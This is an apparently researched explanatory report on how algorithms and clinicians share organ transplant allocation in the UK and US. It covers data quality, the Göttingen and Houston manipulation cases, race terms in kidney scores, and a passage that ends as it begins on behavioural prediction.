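# Algorithms and Human Judgement in Organ Transplant Allocation

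## From donor to recipient: the stages and the people who decide

Organ allocation is the process of choosing which waiting patient receives an organ from a deceased donor. There are too few donors for everyone who could benefit, so organs must be rationed. In the UK and the United States, software does much of the sorting. It compares one donor with the people on the waiting list, removes those who cannot use the organ and ranks the rest in a list called the match run. Clinicians then decide, one patient at a time, whether to accept the organ.

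NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) runs allocation in the UK. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the policy, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. Regional US organ procurement organisations (OPOs) recover the organs and offer them to hospitals. In both countries, the transplant centre is the hospital team that lists patients, answers offers and performs the transplants.

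### The stages in order

Rationing starts before any donor appears. Neuberger's *Rationing life-saving resources* separates selection (who joins the waiting list) from allocation (who receives a donated organ). Software plays little part in selection. A doctor refers a patient with a failing organ to a transplant centre, and the centre's team decides whether to list them. UK patients must meet organ-specific selection criteria, and under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Patient Registration for Transplantation* the registering unit also determines whether the patient is eligible for an NHS transplant. US centres register each candidate with the OPTN and pay a fee, which HRSA's *August 2026 update* (2026) put at $1,268 from October 2026.

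US centres also set limits at this point on the donors they will consider for each patient. The Alliance, a US organisation that supports donation and transplant professionals, notes that centres can change these limits at any time. So a patient may be missing from a match run because of a choice their own doctors made months earlier.

The donor's side begins in an intensive care unit. In the UK, a specialist nurse in organ donation enters the donor's history and test results in a system called DonorPath. Transplant centres read them through its counterpart, TransplantPath. NHS Blood and Transplant requires the retrieving surgeon to verify before starting that all the necessary information is available. In the US, a hospital refers the potential donor to its OPO, which becomes the "host OPO" for that donor. HRSA announced that from 1 October 2026 OPOs would report these referrals on a new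 Ventilated Patient Form, which replaces two older reports.

The next stage is the match run, which OPTN's *Policies* (2024) defines as a process that filters and ranks candidates by medical compatibility and organ-specific criteria. Candidates have no fixed place in a queue because each ranking applies to only one donor. A patient ranked third for Monday's liver may be ranked fortieth for Tuesday's.

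In the UK, organ allocation specialists in the Hub Operations team at NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) make the offers. NHSBT's *Responsibilities of Clinicians for the Acceptance of Organs from Deceased Donors* (2024) makes clear that these specialists have no clinical training. When a centre reports a danger to other recipients, they may ask it to discuss the clinical issues with a specialist nurse. In the US, the host OPO sends offers electronically, and the centre has an hour to decline or enter a "provisional yes", according to OPTN's *Modify Organ Offer Acceptance Limits* (2023). After a centre accepts for one patient, the OPO can still make backup offers to patients lower on the list in case the first transplant does not go ahead.

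In both the UK and the US, a clinician decides whether to accept an organ. In the UK, the final decision rests with the lead surgeon doing or supervising the transplant, who is often not the surgeon who took the call. NHS Blood and Transplant acknowledges that some information will be missing when the surgeon has to choose, especially when the donor dies after circulatory arrest. The surgeon may use an organ against published guidance if that serves the patient, provided that the patient consents and the surgeon records the reasons. In the US, the surgeon or physician responsible for the candidate makes the final decision whether to transplant. HRSA's *Policies* page lists amendments up to November 2025, and none made since the 2024 edition changes that rule.

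A transplant can still be stopped after a centre accepts the organ. When the organ reaches a US operating theatre, the surgeon and a second licensed professional must check the donor's identity, the organ, the recipient and both blood types before the surgeon connects anything. A centre that can't use the organ for the intended patient must release it and tell OPTN why, and the organ then goes to other candidates. UK surgeons who find a cancer or an infection must also telephone Hub Operations at once, because other patients may be about to receive organs from the same donor.

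After the operation, UK hospitals send follow-up data to the registry at three months and then every year. Statisticians use those records when they revise the ranking rules.

| Stage | Data | Algorithm's output | Who is responsible | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Diagnosis, blood group, tissue type, size | None yet | Transplant centre | Correct the record; suspend the patient; change donor criteria |
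| Donor registration | Medical history, test results | None yet | UK: specialist nurse. US: host OPO | Verify; ask for more information |
| Match run | Donor and waiting-list records | Ranked list of eligible patients | UK: NHSBT. US: host OPO, using the OPTN's system | Check the inputs; query a patient's position |
| Offer | Ranked list, donor file | The next patient in order | UK: allocation specialist. US: host OPO | Bypass a patient; abandon the list |
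| Acceptance | Donor file, patient's present condition | Usually no recommendation | Surgeon or physician | Accept or decline |
| Transplant | Organ, labels, blood types | None | Implanting surgeon | Stop; release the organ |
| Follow-up | Survival of graft and patient | None at once | Hospitals report; national bodies review | Rewrite the rules |

### Inside the UK system

The clearest public account of the software is NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, a transparency record that appeared on the UK government's website in June 2025. The system has three parts. An Oracle database, the UK Transplant Registry, holds the donor and patient records. IBM Operational Decision Manager, a rules engine, stores the allocation rules for each organ. A workflow program, IBM Business Automation Workflow, moves data between the two.

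When a donor is registered and consent is in place, the database calls the workflow program, which fetches the minimum data needed on that donor and on everyone actively waiting for the organ. The rules engine then identifies the eligible patients and ranks them. The workflow program writes the ranked list back into the database, and Hub Operations starts making offers from it. The engine does not learn from one donor to the next. Its rules change only when people change them, and some have been in place for years. According to the record, the intestinal scheme dates from 2013, the liver scheme from 2018 and the deceased-donor kidney scheme from 2019.

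Several groups share the work of changing the allocation rules. Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) develop the rules and simulate several versions of a scheme to see what each factor does and how much weight to give it. A working group of clinicians, scientists, managers and patient representatives picks one version, and a separate technology team turns it into code. According to NHSBT's *Policies and guidance* page, a Transplant Policy Review Committee is responsible for formal approval, acting for NHSBT's board. One risk NHSBT lists is that the IT systems may fail to reflect the latest clinical requirements, so that the code no longer matches the agreed policy. A surgeon looking at a ranked list could not easily spot such a mismatch.

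About 7,400 people were waiting for a transplant in the UK in March 2024. On average there were 4 to 5 donors a day, each giving roughly 3.5 organs, which comes to between 5,000 and 6,400 organs a year. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) gives yearly totals of around 2,000 consented donors and 8,000 organs offered. The difference is probably organs that NHSBT offers but nobody retrieves. Every organ offered goes through an allocation scheme. Before these schemes existed, the organ went to the centre nearest the donor hospital, and that centre chose the patient. NHSBT describes the old arrangement as neither equitable nor transparent.

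### What "the algorithm" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three things, and it is easy to argue about one while thinking of another.

In rule-based allocation, people write the rules for who is eligible and what puts one patient ahead of another, and software applies them. NHSBT's engine works this way. OPTN uses the word "algorithm" for both the computer system that prioritises patients and the ranked series of patient groups in its policy.

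Those rules include statistical scores. The US liver rules use MELD, which measures how ill a patient with liver disease is, and the lung rules use a composite score from 0 to 100. The UK liver scheme uses the Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one. Statisticians fit such formulas to the records of past patients. Policy-makers then adopt a fixed formula, and anyone willing to work through it can recompute a result. HRSA lists amendments to the lung score's coefficients alongside other rule changes, each with an effective date.

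Machine-learning advice would go to the clinician and would not change the ranking. A model might estimate how long a particular kidney would last in a particular patient, or how much fat a donor liver contains, based on a photograph. The line between these models and statistical scores is blurry, since both are built from past data. In practice, they differ in whether a person can read the finished formula and whether the output changes anyone's place on the list.

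In 2026, organs in both countries normally reach patients through allocation rules and the scores inside them. Machine learning is much less widely used. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), a position paper published in April by the European Society for Organ Transplantation (ESOT), the field's professional society in Europe, found that relatively few applications had entered routine clinical practice. That is the judgement of a working group of clinicians, data scientists, ethicists and patients, who also surveyed ESOT's members, and it is not based on a hospital-by-hospital count of tools. The prediction tools that have reached the clinic tend to use older statistical methods. iChoose Kidney, for example, uses logistic regression (a standard method for estimating the probability of an event) to compare a patient's risk of death on dialysis with the risk after a transplant.

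The working group wanted AI to assist experts, not replace them. Its main worry was automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output over other evidence. It thought this bias was worse among less experienced clinicians and under time pressure, which an organ offer with a one-hour deadline creates. The group suggested periodic "AI-off" practice so that clinicians stay able to judge for themselves.

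### One patient's organ is another patient's loss

A kidney given to one patient is unavailable to everyone else on the waiting list, and some of them may die waiting. In most of medicine, a good decision for one patient takes little away from others. For example, a doctor who prescribes the right antibiotic for one patient can still prescribe it for the next.

A score that overstates one patient's urgency helps that patient but moves someone else down the list, probably without that person ever hearing of it. Even perfect forecasts would not settle who should get an organ. Suppose one patient will die within weeks without a liver, while another could wait but would live ten years longer with it. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give urgency against benefit, and that is a question about fairness among patients.

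UK policy tells the surgeon who receives the offer to act in the best interest of the recipient, weighing the risks of this organ against the risks of waiting for another. The surgeon is therefore responsible to one patient, while the people who write the ranking are responsible to everyone on the list. These duties can conflict. Declining a mediocre kidney may be right for the patient at the top of the list, but it may also use up some of the limited time in which the kidney can be transplanted.

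The same difference affects how acceptable an opaque model is. A patient can agree to let their own surgeon consult a model that nobody can fully explain, but a patient ranked second by such a model never had that choice and has a stronger claim to know why.

### Override, abandonment and scrutiny

An override is a human decision that departs from the algorithm's output in one case while the algorithm stays in use. A common example is when the software ranks a patient first, but the patient's surgeon refuses the organ as a poor match, and NHSBT offers it to the next person on the same list. The designers expected such refusals, and the surgeon's ability to refuse is an important part of the scheme.

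Abandonment goes further than this, because staff set the ranking aside for the rest of a placement or for a whole period. For example, after one centre after another has turned down a kidney, an OPO's staff might stop working down the match run and give it to a centre that they expect to accept quickly. The patients in between never get an offer. In the US this would normally count as out-of-sequence allocation, which The Alliance defines as a departure from the match run that is also inconsistent with OPTN policy. Skipping a single patient can count too, so abandonment and out-of-sequence allocation overlap but are not the same. OPOs must follow the order unless they have an approved variance, which is a formal permission to work differently. When The Alliance issued its advice, no variance for speeding up placement was in force.

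Scrutiny means examining the data, the rules or the ranking, whether or not anything changes for the organ in question. NHSBT's statisticians check a scheme every three months after it starts, report on it every six months and review it fully at five years. Scrutiny can also come from outside. In a letter of December 2025, HRSA (2025) reported to the OPTN its preliminary finding that some offer responses in the raw match-run data had changed after they were first recorded. Some "yes" or "no" responses had become a "bypass", and some refusals had become acceptances. The final match-run data keep only the latest response for each patient, so an auditor who relied on them could not tell that a response had changed.

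## Where the data come from and how they go wrong

Nurses, surgeons, laboratories and clerks at many hospitals supply the numbers that allocation software uses, and the ranking rules treat a wrong number the same way as a right one. NHS Blood and Transplant lists errors in the recorded data first among the risks for the UK offering schemes, but it gives no error rate.

### Who supplies each input

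| Input | Who measures or enters it | When it goes stale | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor history | UK: specialist nurse. US: OPO staff | Seldom, but it may have gaps from the start | Retrieving surgeon; accepting centre |
| Donor blood tests and imaging | Donor hospital and testing laboratories | Within hours, as the donor's condition changes | Accepting centre, by asking for a repeat |
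| Donor biopsy | A surgeon takes it; a pathologist reads it | It describes one piece of tissue at one moment | A second pathologist |
| Patient's laboratory results | Transplant centre | Within days if the patient is very ill | Centre staff; auditors |
| Diagnosis, height, weight | Transplant centre | When the illness or the patient's weight changes | Centre staff; the patient |
| Tissue type and antibodies | Tissue-typing laboratory | Tissue type: never. Antibodies: after a transfusion, pregnancy or transplant | The laboratory, by retesting |
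| Acceptance criteria | Transplant centre | When the patient's condition or the surgeon's view changes | Centre staff; in practice seldom the patient |
| Follow-up after transplant | Transplant units and other hospitals | Years pass before statisticians use it | Registry data staff |

A deceased donor's medical history comes from hospital notes and from relatives, who may not know about an old cancer or past drug use. Blood results can change by the hour in intensive care, and heavy transfusion can dilute a sample enough to hide an infection. A surgeon weighing an offer therefore learns more from a series of results than from the latest one.

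Most of the data about a patient come from the centre that is trying to get that patient an organ. The main exception is data from tissue-typing laboratories, which identify the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise the body's own cells and test for antibodies against other people's proteins. If a patient has formed new antibodies since the last test, the match run may pair the patient with a kidney that their immune system would attack. Laboratories can catch this before the operation with a crossmatch, which mixes the patient's serum with the donor's cells.

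NHSBT has a data team that checks the UK registry for gaps and sends queries to the centres. NHSBT says the registry captures 100% of transplant donors and recipients, but their records can still contain errors. Statisticians also can't learn anything from the registry about patients whom no centre ever listed.

### How far pathologists agree about a kidney

A biopsy seems to be one of the more objective pieces of information in a donor's file. A surgeon cuts a small piece of kidney, and a pathologist works out what percentage of its filtering units have turned to scar tissue (glomerulosclerosis). The pathologist also grades the scarring between the kidney's tubules and the damage to its blood vessels.

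*Assessment of Organ Quality in Kidney Transplantation by Molecular Analysis* explains that allocation leaves too little time to prepare donor kidney tissue in the usual way, by setting it in wax and applying several special stains. Technicians instead freeze the tissue and use one routine stain. The on-call pathologist who then reads the slide is often not an experienced kidney specialist.

Pathologists looking at the same tissue agree much more on some features than on others. The *European Society for Organ Transplantation (ESOT)-TLJ 3.0 Consensus on Histopathological Analysis* describes a study in which three pathologists independently scored 44 donor biopsies. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between biopsies, so a value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation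 was 0.87 for glomerulosclerosis and 0.71 for tubular atrophy, but only 0.51 for damage to blood vessels and 0.35 for interstitial fibrosis (the scarring between tubules). Most of the variation in the fibrosis scores therefore did not come from real differences between the biopsies.

Agreement gets worse when the readings come from two pieces of tissue instead of one. *Impact of Deceased Donor Kidney Procurement Biopsy Technique on Histologic Accuracy* covers 392 kidneys that one centre transplanted between 2006 and 2016. Each had one biopsy when surgeons removed it from the donor and another once blood was flowing through it in the recipient. The researchers called a kidney "suboptimal" if at least 11% of its filters were scarred (glomerulosclerosis), or if it had moderate or severe fibrosis or vascular disease. The two biopsies led to different classifications for 34% of the kidneys. The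 percentage of scarred filters in the first biopsy explained only 11% to 14% of the variation in the second, depending on how the surgeon had cut the first sample.

Those figures probably make biopsies look somewhat worse than they are. The study includes only transplanted kidneys, which leaves out many badly scarred kidneys, and a narrower range of values tends to weaken a correlation. Still, a test that gives inconsistent results for one kidney in three is a weak reason to discard a kidney.

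The ESOT consensus strongly recommends having an experienced kidney pathologist read the biopsies, and rates the evidence for this as high quality. But the study of 392 kidneys found no link between the pathologist's training and the agreement between biopsies. Kidney specialists had read only 36 of the first biopsies, so the study is weak evidence against the recommendation. The two findings are also compatible, because a specialist can read a slide more reliably even though the small tissue sample may not represent the whole kidney.

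Better slides might help too. *Pilot Randomized Trial Exploring the Impacts of Deceased Donor Kidney Procurement Biopsies* compared frozen sections with the slower permanent kind. Mean glomerulosclerosis was 5.1% in the frozen group and 11.2% in the permanent group. If that gap is real, the preparation method alone could push a kidney across an 11% threshold. But the trial had biopsy results for only 13 kidneys from 10 donors, and the gap could easily be due to chance (P = 0.09).

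Even a reliable biopsy could be a poor guide to how long a kidney will last. *Assessment of Organ Quality* cites a review by Wang and colleagues of 47 studies, all retrospective and poorly designed. Glomerulosclerosis did not predict graft failure in 7 of the 14 studies that examined this. KDPI, the main US donor score for kidneys, does not include biopsy results, so a misleading result causes harm later, when a surgeon reads the file and declines the kidney.

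### Late, missing and misheard results

Allocation rules put expiry dates on some patient data because old data can mislead. Under the US liver rules, a patient with a MELD score of 25 or more needs new blood results entered every seven days, and the results must be no more than 48 hours old. If the centre misses the deadline, the system drops the patient to a lower score. This prevents recovered patients from keeping a high place, but a sick patient can also lose priority because a coordinator was off work.

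Missing data can remove a patient from some match runs. Some children under two can safely receive a heart from a donor of an incompatible blood group if they have few antibodies against it. Under OPTN instructions for the heart listing form, a child is ineligible for such an offer when the antibody measurement is missing or has expired. This is a sensible precaution when the child's current antibody level is unknown, but it means that a late blood test can exclude a child who could safely have accepted the heart.

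Transcription errors are harder to guard against because the wrong value usually looks normal. In August 2011, surgeons in Taiwan transplanted organs from a donor with HIV into five patients, four of them at National Taiwan University Hospital. The laboratory had correctly found the sample "reactive", but a transplant coordinator who took the result by telephone heard and recorded "non-reactive". Nobody compared the entry with the written report before the operations. No rule in an allocation program could have caught the mistake, because "non-reactive" is the correct entry for most donors.

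### Acceptance criteria, the hidden input

A US transplant centre sets some donor limits for individual patients and others for a whole programme. Each kidney programme reports its programme-wide limits, such as the oldest donor it will consider, once a year on OPTN's *Kidney Minimum Acceptance Criteria* form. Staff use these limits to place kidneys from unusual donors efficiently. The programme-wide limits don't apply to offers from within 250 nautical miles, to kidneys with no tissue mismatch or to patients whose antibodies rule out most donors.

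Centres have good reason to narrow a patient's limits, because an offer that a surgeon would never accept wastes time while the organ deteriorates. Narrower limits also help the centre's own record. Regulators track how often each centre accepts the organs offered to it, and The Alliance advises centres to fit the criteria to each patient so that fewer refusals count against them. A centre that narrows the limits too far will look better on this measure, but its patient will not hear about the offers that were screened out.

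A single typing error can rule out an acceptable donor. In an invented example, a liver becomes available from a 62-year-old donor, and four patients have the right blood group and size. Patient A's surgeon will accept donors aged 18 to 65, but whoever enters the upper limit types 56 instead of 65.

| Patient | Score | Donor ages the surgeon accepts | Place with correct entry | Place with A's limit mistyped |
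|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 18–65 | 1 | Absent |
| B | 31 | 18–75 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 29 | 18–60 | Absent | Absent |
| D | 27 | 18–70 | 3 | 2 |

Patient B now gets the first offer. Patient C is also absent from the match run, but that absence is correct because C's surgeon doesn't want a liver from a donor over 60. Someone looking at the match run couldn't tell the two absences apart. There is no blank field or warning, 56 is an ordinary age limit, and the software has applied every rule correctly.

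Suppose patient A's maximum donor age is mistyped as 56 instead of 65, and over six months 40 livers suit A in every respect except perhaps the donor's age. Of these donors, 24 are between 18 and 56, 10 are between 57 and 65, and 6 are older. The mistake makes A eligible for 24 livers instead of 34, a loss of 29%. Because A still appears in other match runs and may still get offers, nobody has an obvious reason to look for a mistake.

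### Germany: false data to raise priority

In July 2012, German newspapers reported that a surgeon at Göttingen University Hospital had supplied false patient data to Eurotransplant, the foundation that allocates organs in Germany and several neighbouring countries. Investigations spread to other hospitals. A common method was to falsely report that liver patients were receiving dialysis.

The false report worked because MELD assigns the maximum creatinine value, 4.0 mg/dL, to a patient who has had dialysis twice in a week. Creatinine is a waste product that failing kidneys leave in the blood, and higher levels raise the score. It contributes 9.57 times its natural logarithm, so for a patient whose true value is 1.0, a false dialysis entry adds 9.57 × ln 4, or about 13 points, on a scale from 6 to 40, which could move the patient ahead of many sicker people.

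A joint commission of the German Medical Association, the hospital federation and the health insurers then audited all 24 German liver programmes and in 2013 reported serious breaches at four. Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter, arguing that his false data could have led to the deaths of patients lower on the waiting list. The regional court acquitted him in 2015, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. The judges accepted that he had supplied false data, but this was not a crime under German law at the time, and they did not find that he had intended anyone's death.

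In 2013 Parliament closed the gap by making it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to falsify a patient's data to gain priority. Hospitals also had to make listing decisions in a conference of staff from several specialties, including someone from outside the transplant team. The commission began inspecting every programme at least once every three years, and could arrive unannounced. These reforms make it much harder for one doctor to falsify a record alone, though a whole team could still agree to do it.

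Public trust suffered, and the number of deceased donors in Germany fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013. The scandal may not explain the whole fall, but if it explains a large part, the false entries reduced the supply by far more organs than they diverted.

### Houston: criteria that no donor could meet

At Memorial Hermann-Texas Medical Center in Houston, altered entries for which donors each patient could accept kept patients from getting organ offers. This did not require changing any patient's medical score. The case centres on the surgeon John Stevenson Bynon Jr., who directed abdominal transplantation there.

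In April 2024, inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies transplant programmes, reviewed the records of 14 liver patients at Memorial Hermann and found that staff had improperly changed 12 of them in the national waiting-list database. Becker's Hospital Review's *New details emerge in Memorial Hermann transplant probe* reports this from inspection documents that the Houston Chronicle obtained. The OPTN's own peer review found "altered candidates' donor criteria to effectively inactivate candidates", as quoted in Community Impact's *Memorial Hermann organ transplant department receives not in good standing notice* (2025). In February 2025 the OPTN declared the hospital a member not in good standing, its most severe sanction.

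Becker's Hospital Review's *Memorial Hermann sanctioned after surgeon altered transplant database* describes one such entry, under which a patient in hospital with sepsis could receive a liver only from a donor who was younger than 6 and weighed between 70 and 200 pounds. A typical six-year-old weighs about 45 pounds. Law & Crime's *Doctor blocked patients from organ transplants by 'manipulating' donor criteria*, citing the New York Times, quotes Sanjay Kulkarni, vice chair of the national transplant system's ethics committee, who described patients in this position as "functionally inactive" because they were on the waiting list but could not get an organ.

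The hospital has conceded part of this. In a statement reported in ABC13's *Memorial Hermann doctor admitted to altering transplant list, records show*, it called the changes inappropriate and said they were limited to the liver programme. It also closed its kidney and pancreas programme because that programme shared a leadership structure with the liver programme. The transplant programme reopened about a year later.

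The criminal case goes further, but its claims are still unproven. A federal grand jury indicted Bynon on 14 January 2026 on five counts of making false statements in health care matters, each carrying up to five years in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas alleges in *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records* that the patients, their families and other members of the medical team didn't know about the changes. CBS News' *Renowned Houston surgeon allegedly faked records to block patients' liver transplants* gives details from the indictment. One patient was allegedly ineligible for about 149 days and died under Bynon's care. Another was allegedly ineligible for about 69 days and died during transplant surgery. A third, who needed a liver urgently, died two days after the alleged change. Two others received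 livers at other hospitals.

Bynon's lawyer says that everything Bynon did was lawful and in good faith. By May 2026 the defence had acknowledged, in a motion to dismiss the case, that he changed the criteria for the five patients. ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records says he did it* (2026) reports his explanation that they were too ill for surgery and that he kept them on the active list until they improved. The defence also argues in the motion that this followed COVID-19 guidance from the United Network for Organ Sharing, the contractor that maintains the database.

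OPTN policy complicates that defence because it defines an active candidate as one "currently suitable for transplantation and eligible to receive organ offers". Patients too ill for surgery don't fit that definition, and a centre can mark them inactive, which colleagues would see. The defence is stronger if the guidance allowed the other method, but that is for the court to decide. The 149 days without eligibility also don't show how many transplants were lost, because a patient with sepsis may have been unfit for any liver that week.

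The latest information on the criminal case comes from an unsigned Puresource News report, a weaker source than the others on this case. Bynon had pleaded not guilty, the judge had heard the motion to dismiss but had not ruled immediately, and the trial was due to start on 22 June 2026. None of this coverage records a verdict. In a civil case, a Texas appeals court ruled on 2 April 2026 that relatives seeking damages could not continue because they had not served an expert report, but that relatives who wanted only to preserve evidence could. According to TCJL, a Texas legal-policy group, the court decided a procedural question and did not decide whether the changes harmed anyone.

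### Which safeguards would have caught these faults

Double entry works best for facts that don't change and that two people can establish separately, such as blood group. OPTN policy requires at least two separate blood typings before listing. A second person checking the written laboratory report in Taiwan would very likely have caught the HIV error. But if two clerks copied the same false dialysis report, their entries would match and the check would miss the error. It would also miss an age limit that a surgeon had set wrongly.

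Range checks reject impossible values, such as a donor aged 400, but they don't catch a 65 entered as 56. They could also miss the Houston entry if they tested each field separately, because some donors are under 6 and many weigh between 70 and 200 pounds, and only the combination is absurd. A better check would run each active patient's criteria against all of last year's donors and flag anyone who matched none, or far fewer than similar patients did. The registries already hold the data for this. The check would have flagged the Houston patient on the first day, and it might have flagged patient A in the example above.

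Audits can catch lies because inspectors compare the database with other evidence. CMS tells its surveyors to read the medical records of a sample of patients and interview staff. OPTN, by contrast, checks hospitals against its membership requirements on an ad hoc basis, using data the hospitals submit, so its reviews don't help against a hospital that submits false data. Even good audits usually come late. The changes alleged in the Houston indictment run from March 2023 to March 2024, and the federal inspection took place in April 2024. German inspectors found the dialysis entries after surgeons had transplanted the livers.

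The 2026 revision of the US data forms, which was open for comment until 14 July 2026, does little to fix these problems. PolicyRisk's *HRSA Updates Organ Transplant Data Forms for Public Input* (2026), a summary of the official notice, lists a new form for patient safety contacts and another for patient transfers, but mentions no new check on acceptance criteria. HRSA expects the full data collection to take about 58,975 more hours a year, but roughly 54,634 of those come from updated counts of how many forms people fill in. One change directly affects an input. For transplants such as hands and faces, staff will register patients on the waiting-list form itself and will no longer have to validate a second form. This gives them fewer chances to make copying errors, but also removes a step at which they could notice a mistake.

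Patients could check some of their own data if somebody showed it to them. In the UK, they can challenge the information behind their position on a match run, and NHSBT promises an explanation whether or not it accepts the challenge. This right is useful, but patients have to suspect a problem before using it. According to CMS, a US transplant programme must give patients a copy of its selection criteria on request. These criteria govern who gets onto the waiting list, so a Houston patient who asked for them would have learned nothing about the donor limits in their own record.

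A yearly printout of those limits in plain words would cost little, and most people who read "donors under 6 years old" would ask why. It would do much less against the German kind of fraud. A patient whose record falsely mentions dialysis benefits from the false entry and may not report it. The patients who lose by it have no right to see anyone else's record, so only an auditor with access to both the database and the hospital's dialysis log can protect them.

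## Which facts about a patient should count

An accurate record can still contain facts that should not affect who gets an organ. For example, a patient's postcode may help predict how long a transplanted kidney will last, because people in poor areas tend to have worse health, but hardly anyone would want an allocation score to use it.

An input can fail in three ways. It can be inaccurate, because the recorded value is wrong or a forecast comes true too rarely to act on. It can be irrelevant to any legitimate aim of allocation, such as saving the patients closest to death, gaining the most years of life from each organ or being fair to people who have waited. Or it can be unacceptable, because using it would wrong the patient even if it predicts well. The postcode fails in this third way, so better data would not solve the problem.

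| Input | Is it accurate? | Is it relevant? | Is it acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Almost always | Yes, to the years a patient may gain | Disputed |
| Race | A crude label for a person's biology | Only as a stand-in for something else | Widely rejected |
| Expected adherence | Forecasts are weak | Yes, missed drugs can cause rejection | Disputed |
| Alcohol use | Past use is partly known; relapse is hard to forecast | Yes, but the sickest drinkers may also gain most | Disputed |
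| Social support | Centres define it differently | Probably, but the evidence is thin | It can penalise poor and isolated people |
| Quality of life | It depends on who does the rating | Yes, if the transplant would improve it | It can penalise disabled people |

### Age

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a kidney. Almost all brought up age without prompting. Some said that younger patients have more life to gain, and others said that older patients are more likely to have complications after surgery. The risk of complications justifies counting age only as a stand-in for poor health, so this argument is weaker when a score already includes heart disease and frailty.

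Another argument for counting age is that everyone deserves a chance to live through the ordinary stages of life, and a 70-year-old has already had that chance. This argument doesn't depend on any prediction. Suppose a 40-year-old and a 70-year-old would each gain ten years from the same liver. Counting only the years gained gives no reason to prefer either patient, but this argument favours the 40-year-old.

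The main objection to giving older patients lower priority is that their lives are no less worth saving. One interviewee wanted everyone to be "treated and kept alive", and another preferred to prioritise by immediate need. Two suggested a compromise in which only patients much older than the others would lose priority. Policy-makers also need to check how age affects the results of a finished formula, since critics of the UK liver score argue that it disadvantages younger patients.

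### Race in kidney measurements

Doctors seldom directly measure how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. Instead, they calculate an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) from the level of creatinine in the blood. For about two decades, the standard US equations raised this estimate for Black patients. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, put the increase at 21% in the first widely used equation, 16% in a later one, and 8% in a version that also used cystatin C, another substance in the blood.

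The race term mattered because US patients who are not yet on dialysis start to gain waiting time once their eGFR falls to 20. If a Black patient's eGFR was 18 without the term, the 21% increase raised it to 21.8, which was too high to qualify. The estimate without the term had to fall to about 16.5 before the patient could start gaining time. Waiting time is a major factor in kidney priority, so the delay also affected every later match run.

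The equation's developers justified the term by saying that Black people have more muscle on average and therefore produce more creatinine. If this were right, removing the term would make the estimate less accurate for Black patients as a group, and some specialists opposed removal as an unscientific concession. Obayemi and colleagues call the claim about muscle a misconception without evidence. Even a correction that is right on average would be wrong for many individuals, because race is a poor guide to how much muscle one person has. The smaller increase in the cystatin C version suggests that race was partly a proxy for something a laboratory could measure.

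A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended removing race from estimates of kidney function in 2021, and OPTN prohibited race-based estimates from 27 July 2022. The ban alone made little difference at first to the number of Black candidates added to the kidney list. According to OPTN, centres added 6,605 in the six months before the ban and 6,629 in the six months after.

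Patients already on the list had still lost waiting time. From 5 January 2023, kidney programmes had a year to tell everyone on their lists about the change, find the Black patients it affected and apply for earlier starting dates for them. A patient's waiting time could start from the date of a blood result that gave an eGFR above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the national effect of this correction among 181,314 kidney candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 of them had received extra waiting time, HealthDay reports. The median gain was 1.7 years, but the total of 51,061 years averages 2.4 per patient, so some patients gained far more than others. Among Black candidates, the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings. The study compared rates before and after the change, so other causes are hard to rule out completely.

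The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the rise came right after the policy change and then levelled off. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that rates have since begun to decline, and that experts blame barriers to getting onto the list. Some levelling off was to be expected, because a single grant of waiting time mostly helps people who were already near the top of the list and doesn't help patients whom no doctor refers.

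Missing records limited the correction too. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 potentially eligible patients gained time, by an average of 2.7 years and in one case by 21. Another 104 had no suitable laboratory result in the hospital's records, often because other clinics had done the early blood tests. Of the rest, nine had died, 26 had left the list and 26 had already received a transplant. Other centres have reported success rates of 26% and 54%, and CU Anschutz puts the national figure at 32% of Black candidates' listings in the first year. Centres could probably raise their success rates by helping patients find old blood tests.

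The correction also moved other patients down the list. This seems fair, since part of their lead came from the faulty equation. The correction doesn't settle whether anybody owes compensation for the lost years. In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia let a Black veteran proceed with a race discrimination suit against the United Network for Organ Sharing over inflated kidney-function scores, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*.

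KDPI, the US score for donor kidneys, also used to include the donor's race. The formula multiplied the estimated risk of graft failure by about 1.2 for a Black donor, so two donors with the same age, health and blood results could get different scores. The reason for the term was that kidneys from Black donors had failed somewhat sooner on average. Much of that difference may come from variants of a gene called APOL1, and only a minority of Black donors carry the two copies that raise the risk. The race term also gave worse scores to kidneys from the majority who don't. OPTN removed it in October 2024, along with the donor's hepatitis C status. Centres can't correct the old scores as they corrected waiting time, because surgeons have already transplanted those kidneys or turned them down.

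### Adherence and alcohol: the case for prediction

Transplant patients must take drugs for life to stop their immune system from attacking the organ, and some liver patients return to heavy drinking. UK guidelines already tell liver centres to select patients who are likely to attend follow-up and avoid harmful drinking. Those judgements affect who joins the waiting list. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) defend also using forecasts of behaviour to set priority among patients already on it.

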